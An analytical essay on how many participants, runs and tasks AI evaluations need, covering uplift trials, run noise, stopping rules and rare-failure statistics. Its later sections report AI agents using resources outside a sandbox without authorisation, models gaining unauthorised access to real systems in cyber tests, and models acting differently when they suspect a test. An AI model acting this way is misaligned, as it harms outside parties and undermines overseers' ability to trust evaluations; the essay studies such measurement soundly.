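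### Why the first participants can be worth almost nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984), proved that under certain smoothness conditions the first tiny amount of information has zero marginal value. Someone who clearly prefers one action will still prefer it after a very small change in belief. The value rises faster once a result could plausibly move the estimate past the break-even point, until diminishing returns set in.

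The repeat laboratory trial shows this pattern. Under the assumptions above, the government agency expects an uplift of 3 points and would add a safeguard if the uplift were above 5.

| People per arm | EVSI | Value added by each extra pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 million | $0.01 million |
| 2 | $0.4 million | $0.3 million |
| 5 | $4 million | $1.3 million |
| 10 | $13 million | $1.8 million |
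| 20 | $29 million | $1.6 million |
| 40 | $50 million | $1.0 million |
| 75 | $69 million | $0.5 million |

The first pair of participants is worth about $13,000, barely more than the $12,000 they cost. The value of an extra pair is highest with five to ten people per arm, then declines.

The slow initial rise in value matters most when a study has large fixed costs. If the stakes were a tenth as high, a trial with five people per arm would be worth about $0.4 million but cost $1.1 million. One with 75 per arm would be worth $6.9 million and cost $1.9 million. In that case, a planner who could not afford the larger trial should not run one at all, unless a small trial could avoid most of the fixed costs.

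The slow start disappears if the decision-maker has no initial preference. If the agency expected an uplift of exactly 5 points, any evidence could tip the decision. The first pair of participants would be worth about $25 million, and five people per arm about $54 million.

The normal formula also works poorly for yes-or-no outcomes in so few people. Suppose the agency already knew that 7% of novices succeed with the internet alone, so it only had to test people with AI. If the success rate with AI had a beta distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, testing one novice would be worth about $5 million, because a success would raise the estimate to 12.5%, just above the break-even rate of 12%. Testing five would be worth about $20 million. Radner and Stiglitz's result concerns small amounts of information, but one success at a rare outcome can provide a large amount.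 However, the calculation relies on the 7% base rate from an earlier trial, and novices in another laboratory may have a different one.

### What ten people in a laboratory can teach

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common, harmless three-day task. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. One person in the internet-only group finished on the first attempt, compared with three in the group with o1.

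If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about half the time. The result still has some value as a prior for another study of the same task. Updating flat priors on both success rates with this result gives an expected uplift of 29 points, with a standard deviation of 24 points, and an 88% probability that AI helps.

That figure is fragile. Romero-Severson and colleagues measured success by a final laboratory test of the product. After two attempts, two people with the internet alone and three with AI had succeeded by this measure. Those results give a 72% probability that AI helps. The participants also had expert help whenever they got stuck.

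The pilot was more useful for learning how to run such a study. An early version let volunteers talk to the AI and show it the equipment, but they kept getting instructions from it to press red buttons that did not exist, so the team switched to text. The team also learned that the task was too easy to show much uplift, since most people with only the internet eventually finished it.

The core tasks in the 2025 novice trial were too hard, and a pilot could have revealed this. In a pilot of 20 novices with the internet alone, the chance of at most one success would have been 62% at the success rate the trial found (6.6%), but 9% at the rate the planners assumed (18.8%). A result that low could have led the planners to choose an easier main outcome before the trial began. A pilot can be useful in this way without showing a significant difference, and Li and colleagues' work suggests that requiring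 one would change whom to recruit.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power at all. They say that people vary too much and that regulators are not currently making a single go/no-go decision that depends on the answer. They would rather record in detail where people make mistakes and how AI affects those mistakes. Such observations can be very valuable for choosing among safeguards. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. But companies do decide whether to release models, and the size of the uplift matters for that decision, as well as how it comes about.

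They also suggest a rule of thumb for sample size. The AI group should have about 1/p people, where p is the probability that a determined attacker gives up after a failure. If p is 1%, the group needs about 100 people. The rule treats 100 attempts by one attacker as equivalent to single attempts by 100 people, which is wrong if people differ in ability. Someone who lacks a crucial skill may fail every time. Even if everyone had the same 1% chance of success, all 100 people would fail 37% of the time. The rule also omits the cost of the study and the harm from a wrong decision.

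Their advice to divide the work into segments is better. Every participant attempts each segment, even after failing an earlier one, so the study gets several measurements from each person. This is similar to raising k, although a person's results on different segments are likely to be correlated.

### A large effect on a computer

A small sample is less of a problem when the effect is large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose roughly three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, though the paper describes the 4.16 as a multiple of accuracy.

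The study had 57 participants. Ten worked on six of the eight problem sets, alternating between using AI and not using it, and the other 47 typically did one coding task each. Most of the evidence on written questions therefore comes from ten people, however many questions they answered.

Even the lower end of the interval is a big improvement, so more participants would be unlikely to change a decision that depends on novices' scores at a computer. That improvement does not settle decisions about what novices can do in a laboratory, because the 2025 novice trial found no clear benefit there, and a larger computer study would not explain why. Models working alone often beat the novices who used them, so testing the model without people may be a cheaper way to answer some of these questions.

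### Advice on sample size

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from the summer of 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies they discussed ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000.

The practitioners mostly complained that companies changed the models partway through a study, that people in the comparison group could easily use AI in secret, and that results quickly went out of date. Paskov and colleagues left statistical estimation out of their framework because the problems practitioners reported did not concern it. Money did limit recruitment, though. One researcher studied law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Another pointed out that researchers can't simply rerun a human study on a new model, as they can a benchmark.

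These complaints are a good reason to spend money on reducing bias before adding participants, but they don't show that the studies were large enough. The 2025 novice trial was larger than the median and still had low power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for much larger samples. It recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05, because early false positives could mislead a young field. It also recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes about 170 to 300 people per group at the 0.005 threshold, compared with 100 to 175 at 0.05. Testing whether the effect differs between two kinds of people takes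 about four times as many. A study with the practitioners' median of 110 people, split evenly between two groups, would have about 24% power to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the 0.005 threshold.

A strict threshold may be sensible for deciding what the field should treat as established, but using it to decide when to act can be costly. In the repeat laboratory trial with 75 people per arm, the estimated uplift would have to be nearly 13 points to pass a two-sided test at 0.005. If the agency added the safeguard only after such a result, the trial's EVSI would fall from $69 million to about $37 million.

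Kelly and colleagues also recommend piloting the full procedure and reporting τ², which would help later planners decide how many tasks to give each person. They ask researchers to state before the study how large an effect would matter in practice. If researchers set that figure at the break-even point of a real decision, someone planning the next study could use it to calculate an EVSI.

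## Repeated runs of a noisy capability evaluation

An AI model tested without people can start each attempt fresh, unlike a participant in an uplift study, so evaluators can run it on the same task hundreds of times. Each run costs money, so the planner has to decide how many are worth paying for.

The same model can get quite different scores on the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on 500 programming tasks, with two sets of tools and two randomness settings, and ran each configuration ten times. Depending on the configuration, the best of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the worst. A new model that beats its predecessor by 3 points on a single run may therefore be no better.

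Part of the variation is deliberate, because a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but scores varied at least as much at that setting. Servers process many requests in parallel, and small differences in how they group and round the calculations can change a token. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

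### Run noise, task noise and the test gap

Run noise is one of the errors in a score. Task noise comes from the choice of tasks, since another 50 tasks of the same kind might be easier or harder for the model. The test gap is the difference between what the test measures and the capability that matters for the decision. For example, the test might stop the model sooner than a real user would.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates run noise from task noise by splitting the variance of a result into a part between tasks and a part between runs of the same task. With N tasks and k runs of each,

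standard error = √( (between-task variance + run-to-run variance / k) / N )

Suppose a test has 50 tasks, a between-task variance of 0.15 and a run-to-run variance of 0.10. The standard error is 7.1 percentage points with one run per task, 5.8 with five, and 5.5 with unlimited runs. With one run on each of 100 tasks it is 5.0, so doubling the number of tasks reduces the error more than any number of repeated runs.

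These variances are realistic. One model in the 60,000 runs solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, and its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run. At that success rate, a single run on 500 tasks has a total standard error of about 2.1 points, so run noise made up roughly half of the variance. Rerunning the test to judge the score's accuracy would miss the other half. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their error bars on run noise alone.

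Task noise does not matter if the decision concerns only the tasks in the test, as it might for a company that wants a model to do 200 particular jobs. It usually matters in tests of dangerous capabilities, where the tasks are a small sample of what a user might attempt. Neither repeating the runs nor adding more tasks of the same kind reduces the test gap.

### What more runs are worth

All figures in this illustration are assumed. A developer must decide whether to add a safeguard to a model. The safeguard is worth adding if the model's real success rate on a type of dangerous task is above 50%. A wrong choice costs $1 million for each percentage point between the real rate and 50%. The prior for the real rate has a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so without a test the developer would leave the safeguard out. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is $1.98 million.

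The table uses the formula for two actions and the variances above. Its last column assumes that the test gap is unknown, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Test | Standard error (points) | EVSI with no test gap | EVSI with a test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 7.1 | $1.35 million | $0.77 million |
| 50 tasks, five runs each | 5.8 | $1.51 million | $0.84 million |
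| 50 tasks, endless runs | 5.5 | $1.55 million | $0.85 million |
| 100 tasks, one run each | 5.0 | $1.61 million | $0.87 million |
| Endless tasks | 0 | $1.98 million | $1.00 million |

The test gap caps the EVSI at about half of the EVPI. If the gap has standard deviation b and the prior has standard deviation σ₀, the standard deviation of the posterior mean can't exceed σ₀²/√(σ₀² + b²), however many runs and tasks the developer pays for. If the developer halved the gap's standard deviation to 5 points, the test with 50 tasks and five runs each would be worth $1.27 million, more than a test with unlimited tasks and runs but the larger gap.

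The gap also lowers the value of repeats. Going from one run per task to five takes 200 more runs, which cost $4,000 at an assumed $20 each. They add about $160,000 to the EVSI without the gap and about $60,000 with it, so they are worth buying either way. If each point were worth $10,000 instead of $1 million, they would add about $1,600 without the gap and $600 with it, which is less than they cost, so the developer should run each task once.

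New tasks can cost far more than new runs, because someone has to write and check them. The formula for dividing effort between people and tasks works here too, with tasks in place of people and runs in place of tasks. If a new task costs 25 times as much as a run, the formula gives about four runs per task.

### When repeats help most

Repeated runs are more valuable when comparing two models on the same tasks. The same tasks tend to be hard for both models, so much of the task noise cancels out of the difference between their scores, while the run noise from the two models adds up. Suppose the between-task variance of the difference is 0.03 and each model has a run-to-run variance of 0.10. With 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 6.8 points with one run per task, 3.7 with five and 2.4 with unlimited runs.

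Wang compared many pairs of models and found that run noise usually exceeded task noise. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analysis ignored that they had answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many runs reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

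Training the same model again can produce a different score, which adds another source of noise when a developer is choosing between training methods. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured this noise by training ten small models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. Evaluating one finished model repeatedly does not reduce it, so the developer may need to train several copies.

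Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times and using a power analysis to choose the number of runs. Repeating runs is sound when the differences are small, but a power analysis doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake, here or in medicine.

When people grade a model's answers, evaluators also have to choose how many raters to use per answer. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated thousands of ways to divide a budget between items and raters, using real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar subjects. They found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and reliable results often need more than ten.

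The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depends on the purpose. For testing whether a model agrees with the majority of raters, more items help more than more raters per item. If the test is meant to show whether the model reflects the full range of opinion, each item needs more raters, because their disagreement is part of what the test measures. Around 1,000 ratings, divided well, can be enough for a difference between two models to reach p < 0.05, but a decision-maker still has to work out what that difference is worth.

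### A tool that stops when the estimate is precise

Most evaluators fix the number of runs in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released a tool in 2026 that decides during the evaluation. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces the tool, called optstop, and Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gives the details. It tracks a credible interval, the range that contains the success rate with a stated probability, by default 97%. It does this both for each task and for a whole group of tasks, and it stops sampling when either of two rules applies:

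- **Precision.** The interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points.
- **Stabilisation.** The interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool fits a line to its most recent widths and checks that the slope is close to zero.

If neither rule applies, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

Early stopping is risky when a model rarely succeeds, because a string of failures produces a narrow interval near zero. By default, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, and makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.65%, Pilditch set this safeguard to apply below 10%. The tool stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7% without the safeguard, and continued to 910 runs with an estimate of 0.8% when it was on. Under the default threshold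 of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered the safeguard.

Pilditch tested the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and difficulty, each with about 200 tasks and ten planned runs per task. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. Its final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from those of the full evaluation by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so these tests never triggered the safeguard.

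The savings depend on the plan of ten runs per task. In all three pass/fail tests, the tool used more than 200 runs before stopping, so an evaluator who had planned one run per task would probably have saved nothing. The largest savings, 93% to 97%, came from tests with continuous scores, where each run provides more information than a pass or a fail. AISI says that smaller designs may save less, but that saving even a few runs can be worthwhile when each is long and expensive.

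The tool's interval also leaves out task noise, because it covers only the average success rate on the tasks in the test. With 200 tasks and a between-task variance of 0.15, an interval 5 points wide for those tasks becomes at least 12 points wide for the broader capability they represent.

This probably explains one of Pilditch's results. In simulations where the target was the average over all possible tasks, intervals meant to contain it 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to small samples and an indirect target. In those simulations, task noise was as large as the noise left after ten runs per task. An interval that accounts only for run noise should then contain the target 82% of the time, close to the 80% Pilditch found.

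### Precise enough or settled enough

A decision-maker would stop when further runs are no longer worth their cost, which can be earlier or later than optstop would stop. In an example with the company's 200 jobs, the company will use the model if it succeeds more than half the time, and each percentage point above or below 50% is worth $1 million. These are the jobs the company needs done, so there is no task noise. The example also assumes no test gap. The run-to-run variance is 0.10 and each run costs $20. An interval 5 points wide then takes about 750 runs.

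Suppose the model succeeds in 140 of the first 200 runs, with one run per job. The estimate is 70%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, so it is about nine standard errors above break-even. No plausible result from further runs would change the decision. The precision rule would still require another 550 runs, which would cost $11,000.

Now suppose the estimate after 750 runs is 51%. Under the precision rule, the company would stop, but the true rate could easily be below 50%. Another 750 runs would have an EVSI of about $43,000 and cost $15,000, so the company should continue.

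The stabilisation rule is closer to a cost-benefit test because it responds to diminishing returns, but it ignores what a run costs and what a better decision is worth. Under a rule based on the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), evaluators would continue as long as they expected some further batch of runs to be worth its cost, as in the adaptive trial by Dymock and colleagues. They should check large batches as well as small ones, because a few more runs may add almost no value even when a few hundred more would be useful. AISI's guide to its evaluation software, *Early Stopping*, explains how evaluators can supply their own stopping rule, which could be based on ENBS.

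Pilditch considers rules that stop when the evidence favours one of two hypotheses, but prefers rules based on precision because evaluators often want to describe a model's performance, not test a hypothesis. That is reasonable for an organisation whose results inform many readers. One government might act at a success rate of 20% and another at 60%, and a precise estimate helps both. An evaluator who knows the threshold in advance has much less reason to seek a precise estimate when the success rate is far from it.

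### Spending a fixed budget on the harder comparison

Khosravi and Huo, in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (September 2026), design an evaluation to help an organisation decide whether its people and an AI model should keep working together. They should do so only if the team does better than either the people or the model alone. To find out, the organisation has to repeat some tasks without the people or without the model. Its budget is fixed, so it must choose which tasks to repeat and how.

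Their method starts with a pilot in which all three arrangements do every task. The pilot shows how far the team seems to be ahead in each comparison and which outcomes are hard to predict. Every later task then gets a probability of being repeated by people alone and another of being repeated by the model alone. For each comparison, this probability is proportional to

√(prediction error / cost of a repeat) / estimated lead

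with limits at both ends and an adjustment that balances the two comparisons. More of the budget therefore goes to the comparison that is harder to settle. The organisation draws the repeats at random, corrects for the unequal probabilities, and keeps the team if it is significantly ahead in both comparisons.

In a simulation where the team was 4 points ahead of the people and 16 points ahead of the model, this design correctly found in 77.1% of trials that the team beat both, compared with 65.1% for a standard design based only on prediction error and cost. When the team was 4 points ahead in both comparisons, the new design did worse than the standard one, at 39.1% against 44.4%. The two comparisons were equally hard, but noise in the pilot led the new design to favour one of them.

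Another simulation shows that choosing measurements to maximize information can differ from choosing them to reach the right decision. A design intended to maximize information about the two leads split its measurements evenly and led to the right decision 59.5% of the time. The new design did so 76.3% of the time with the same budget, and a Bayesian design intended to improve the decision did so 75.2% of the time.

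Neither figure is an EVSI. The method maximises the chance of a significant result, so it can use much of the budget to test a lead so small that a mistake about it would do little harm. It also treats the budget as fixed. In the real clinical data that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than AI alone in all six settings. They note that the answer there would be the same however the budget was allocated. If the prior already reflected such clear differences, an EVSI calculation could have shown in advance that a large evaluation was unnecessary.

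### More runs or longer ones

Evaluators could instead spend the money for repeats on longer runs. Most limit the number of tokens a model may use on a task, and a model that reaches the limit fails even if it could have finished with more. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved around 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The time horizon here is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

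Repeating short runs can't reveal this error. In one simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a token limit below 30 million. At such a limit, a thousand runs would all fail, and the interval would narrow around a success rate of zero. The safeguard in optstop would prompt more runs with the same token limit.

Longer runs don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits on several tests far above their usual levels:

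| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

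The gain from extra tokens varied between models by about as much as its average, so an evaluator can't correct a mathematics score from short runs by adding 12 points. Newer models also tend to gain more, so a token limit that suited last year's models may be too low for this year's.

Suppose the developer deciding about the safeguard can spend 500 million tokens on 50 tasks, either on ten runs per task at 1 million tokens each or on one run per task at 10 million. If short runs understate the success rate by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 11, the developer can correct for the average but not for the variation. Ten short runs per task then have an EVSI of about $0.76 million, compared with $1.35 million for one long run, assuming that 10 million tokens are enough. If extra length makes no difference, ten short runs are better, with an EVSI of $1.53 million.

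It can therefore be good to start with a few long runs on a sample of tasks, because they show whether the success rate is still rising at the usual limit. If it is, the evaluator can combine cheap short runs on many tasks with long runs on some of them, much as the asthma study combined rough and precise costs. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of long runs from short ones. A high limit may also cost less than it seems, because a run can end as soon as the model succeeds.

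The choice also depends on whether a user could try repeatedly. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the largest budgets, using ten shorter runs raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where three of the newest models did better with a single long run.

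Scoring the best of ten attempts measures a different capability from averaging all ten. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, and loses little when one fails, needs only one success. For that threat, the evaluator should set the threshold for the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as the attacker could make. If one failure would expose the attacker, the success rate of a single attempt matters more. The two measures can differ considerably. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a model that solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

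## Counting rare dangerous behaviour in AI models

Capability tests usually produce plenty of successes and failures to count, but a test for rare dangerous behaviour, such as an AI agent breaking into a system without permission, often produces no examples of that behaviour.

If a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 runs without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A developer needs more than this bound to decide whether to release the model, or to judge whether the runs were worth doing.

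### When a clean result can change the decision

All figures in this example are assumed. A developer can release a model for 1 million uses. Each use brings a benefit of 50 cents and each failure does $100 of harm, so release is worthwhile only if the failure rate is below 0.5%. The total stakes are $100 million (1 million uses times $100 per failure). The prior for the failure rate is a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1% and is about as informative as 100 earlier runs with one failure. Without data, the developer holds the model back because the mean is above 0.5%, although the prior gives a 39% chance that the rate is below 0.5%.

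After k failures in n runs, the posterior mean is (1 + k)/(100 + n). Even with no failures, this is below 0.5% only if n is above 100. A test of up to 100 runs therefore has an EVSI of exactly zero. For larger tests,

EVSI = stakes × Σ_k P(k) × max(0, 0.005 − (1 + k)/(100 + n))

where P(k) is the chance of k failures, averaged over the prior. With 200 runs, a clean result has a 33% chance and lowers the estimate to 0.33%, so the EVSI is 0.33 × 0.00167, or 0.00055 of the stakes. The EVPI is 0.00106 of the stakes, or $106,000.

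The table uses an assumed cost of $20 per run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so $20 would pay for a run that reads 1.5 million tokens and writes 200,000.

| Runs | Most failures that still allow release | EVSI as a share of the stakes | EVSI | Cost | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never release | 0 | $0 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |
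| 200 | 0 | 0.00055 | $55,000 | $4,000 | $51,000 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.00075 | $75,000 | $8,000 | $67,000 |
| 800 | 3 | 0.00089 | $89,000 | $16,000 | $73,000 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 0.00099 | $99,000 | $40,000 | $59,000 |

The best size is about 800 runs, and anything from 600 to 1,000 comes within $1,500 of the maximum.

A cautious developer might instead release the model only if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 0.5%. With 800 runs, the model would pass only if it had no failures, and the EVSI would fall to about $43,000. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3%, which is safe enough to release, would have a 9% chance of passing. If the developer allowed up to three failures, that chance would be 78%.

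The zero value of a 100-run test depends heavily on the prior. A Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution also has a mean of 1%, but it describes a belief that most models almost never misbehave and a few do so often. Under that prior, 11 clean runs are enough to justify release and a 100-run test is worth about $320,000, so the prior's mean alone is not enough to size a test.

The value of a test also depends on what the developer would do without one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Claude Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, a test of 43 runs could never justify releasing a model that the developer would otherwise hold back. But if the break-even rate were 2%, the developer would release the model without a test, and two failures in 43 runs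 would be enough to stop the release. The test would then be worth about $35,000 and cost $860. A test can therefore reveal an unexpected danger even when it is far too small to show that a model is safe.

### How much evidence a clean result provides

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from July, works out how many clean runs it takes to change someone's mind. Kaur compares an unacceptable failure rate p with an acceptable one, rp, where r is less than 1. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ. To multiply them by τ or less, the test needs

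n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p)/(1 − rp)) ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

If a model's rate of dangerous behaviour is either an unacceptable 1% or an acceptable 0.5%, 138 clean runs halve the odds that it is the unacceptable one, and 458 cut those odds to a tenth. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same reductions take 1,386 and 4,602 clean runs. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore informative about fairly common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. At the lower pair of rates, a clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds by only 0.77.

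Kaur derives τ from the release decision. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are O₀, then τ is 1/(L × O₀). With even odds and an L of 100, τ is 0.01. The evaluation then needs 915 clean runs if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

Linking the evidence to the losses improves on a fixed error rate. But the formula gives the size at which a result with no failures leaves the decision-maker indifferent between release and delay, so the EVSI is zero up to that size. In the earlier example, that size is 100 runs, while the best size is about 800. A test that allows no failures can also be very hard to pass. A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would get through 915 runs without a failure only about 1% of the time. A useful test for that decision has to be larger and allow some failures.

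When failures are rare, finding one is much stronger evidence than finding none. Kaur calculates that with an unacceptable rate of 0.01% and 520 runs, a single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result, on a logarithmic scale. At 1%, a clean result provides more evidence than a single failure, because a model that failed at that rate would probably have failed several times.

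Kaur also treats 100,000 runs as the most that is feasible. With that many runs, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%. Whether that limit holds depends on the stakes. At $20 each, 100,000 runs cost $2 million, which would be a modest price if the result could change a decision worth billions.

### Which difference matters

AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

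Telling 3.1% from 3.3% with 80% power takes about 120,000 runs per model, which would cost $4.8 million for both models at $20 per run. Telling 3.3% from 39% takes about 20 runs per model. These sample sizes don't show whether either comparison is worth making. If a developer has to use one of the two newer models and they are otherwise equal, it can pick the one with the lower observed rate. Picking the worse model would cost $200,000 over a million uses at $100 per failure, even if every use offered the same temptation as the test.

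*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which agents get routine tasks that something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Real uses rarely present this situation. Anthropic warned that the measured rates are not real-world probabilities, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report.

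Suppose that models respond to a similar opening in real use as they do in the test, and that the break-even rate is again 0.5% of all uses. If one use in 1,000 contains such an opening, all three models are far below break-even. If one in ten does, Mythos 5 fails in 3.9% of uses and the newer models in about 0.3%, so only Mythos 5 is too risky. One newer model is above break-even and the other below it only if between 15.2% and 16.1% of uses contain an opening. A survey of how often real sandboxes have such openings would probably improve the decision more than another 100,000 test runs.

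The definition of a failure also matters more than the gap between 3.1% and 3.3%. 杨 reports that Siren has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that Anthropic separately counts how often a model reaches outside the sandbox, uses what is there, and uses it without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used something there without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%. The 3.1%, 3.3% and 39% figures appear to be the second count, which covers any use of what is outside the sandbox.

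Attempts to reach outside the sandbox are common enough to estimate with a few hundred runs, but estimating unauthorised use takes far more. As with partial progress in the laboratory trial, measuring the more common event helps only to the extent that it predicts the harmful one. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, made it reach outside up to 96% less often. Adding such a description to every agent's instructions costs a developer almost nothing, so expensive measurements should be kept for costlier decisions, such as whether to delay a release.

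Outsiders often can't tell which difference would change a developer's decision. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about the model's biology tests. Scores rose, but Anthropic decided they had not crossed its next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold.

### When runs fail together

The rule of three and the Beta calculation assume independent runs. In practice, testers often run the same scenario many times or write many versions of one prompt, and the model tends to fail on all of them or none. The usual correction divides the number of runs by

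1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. Kaur gives an example with 25 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, which makes the divisor 3.4, so each set of 25 runs counts as about seven.

Kaur calls this correction an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from scenario to scenario. When failures are rare and the test is clean, that model discounts the runs less than the correction does. With the same figures, each set of 25 runs counts as about 12. A clean test in the earlier example would need a little over 200 runs, instead of 100, to justify release. Running more scenarios fewer times each would remove most of this loss.

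It isn't always clear what unit a published count uses. Kaur cites a report that Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, gave harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of prompts that can produce harm is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, and on one of the four prompts about half the answers were bad. Readers can't use the published count to work out the share of answers that are harmful, which matters more to users. The unit is also unclear when a human tester adapts each attempt to the last. A hundred such attempts form one campaign, which Kaur counts as one trial.

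The clearest real example is in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The risk depends on how often somebody makes such a mistake and what a model does when it happens. Most of the 481 million transcripts contain no information about what a model does in that situation, so dividing four by 481 million, which gives a rate below one in 100 million, is not a reliable estimate of the risk.

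Anthropic's first search had also missed the fourth incident. If a search catches only half of all failures, finding no failures in n runs supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined its models' internal workings. A judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice or action in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

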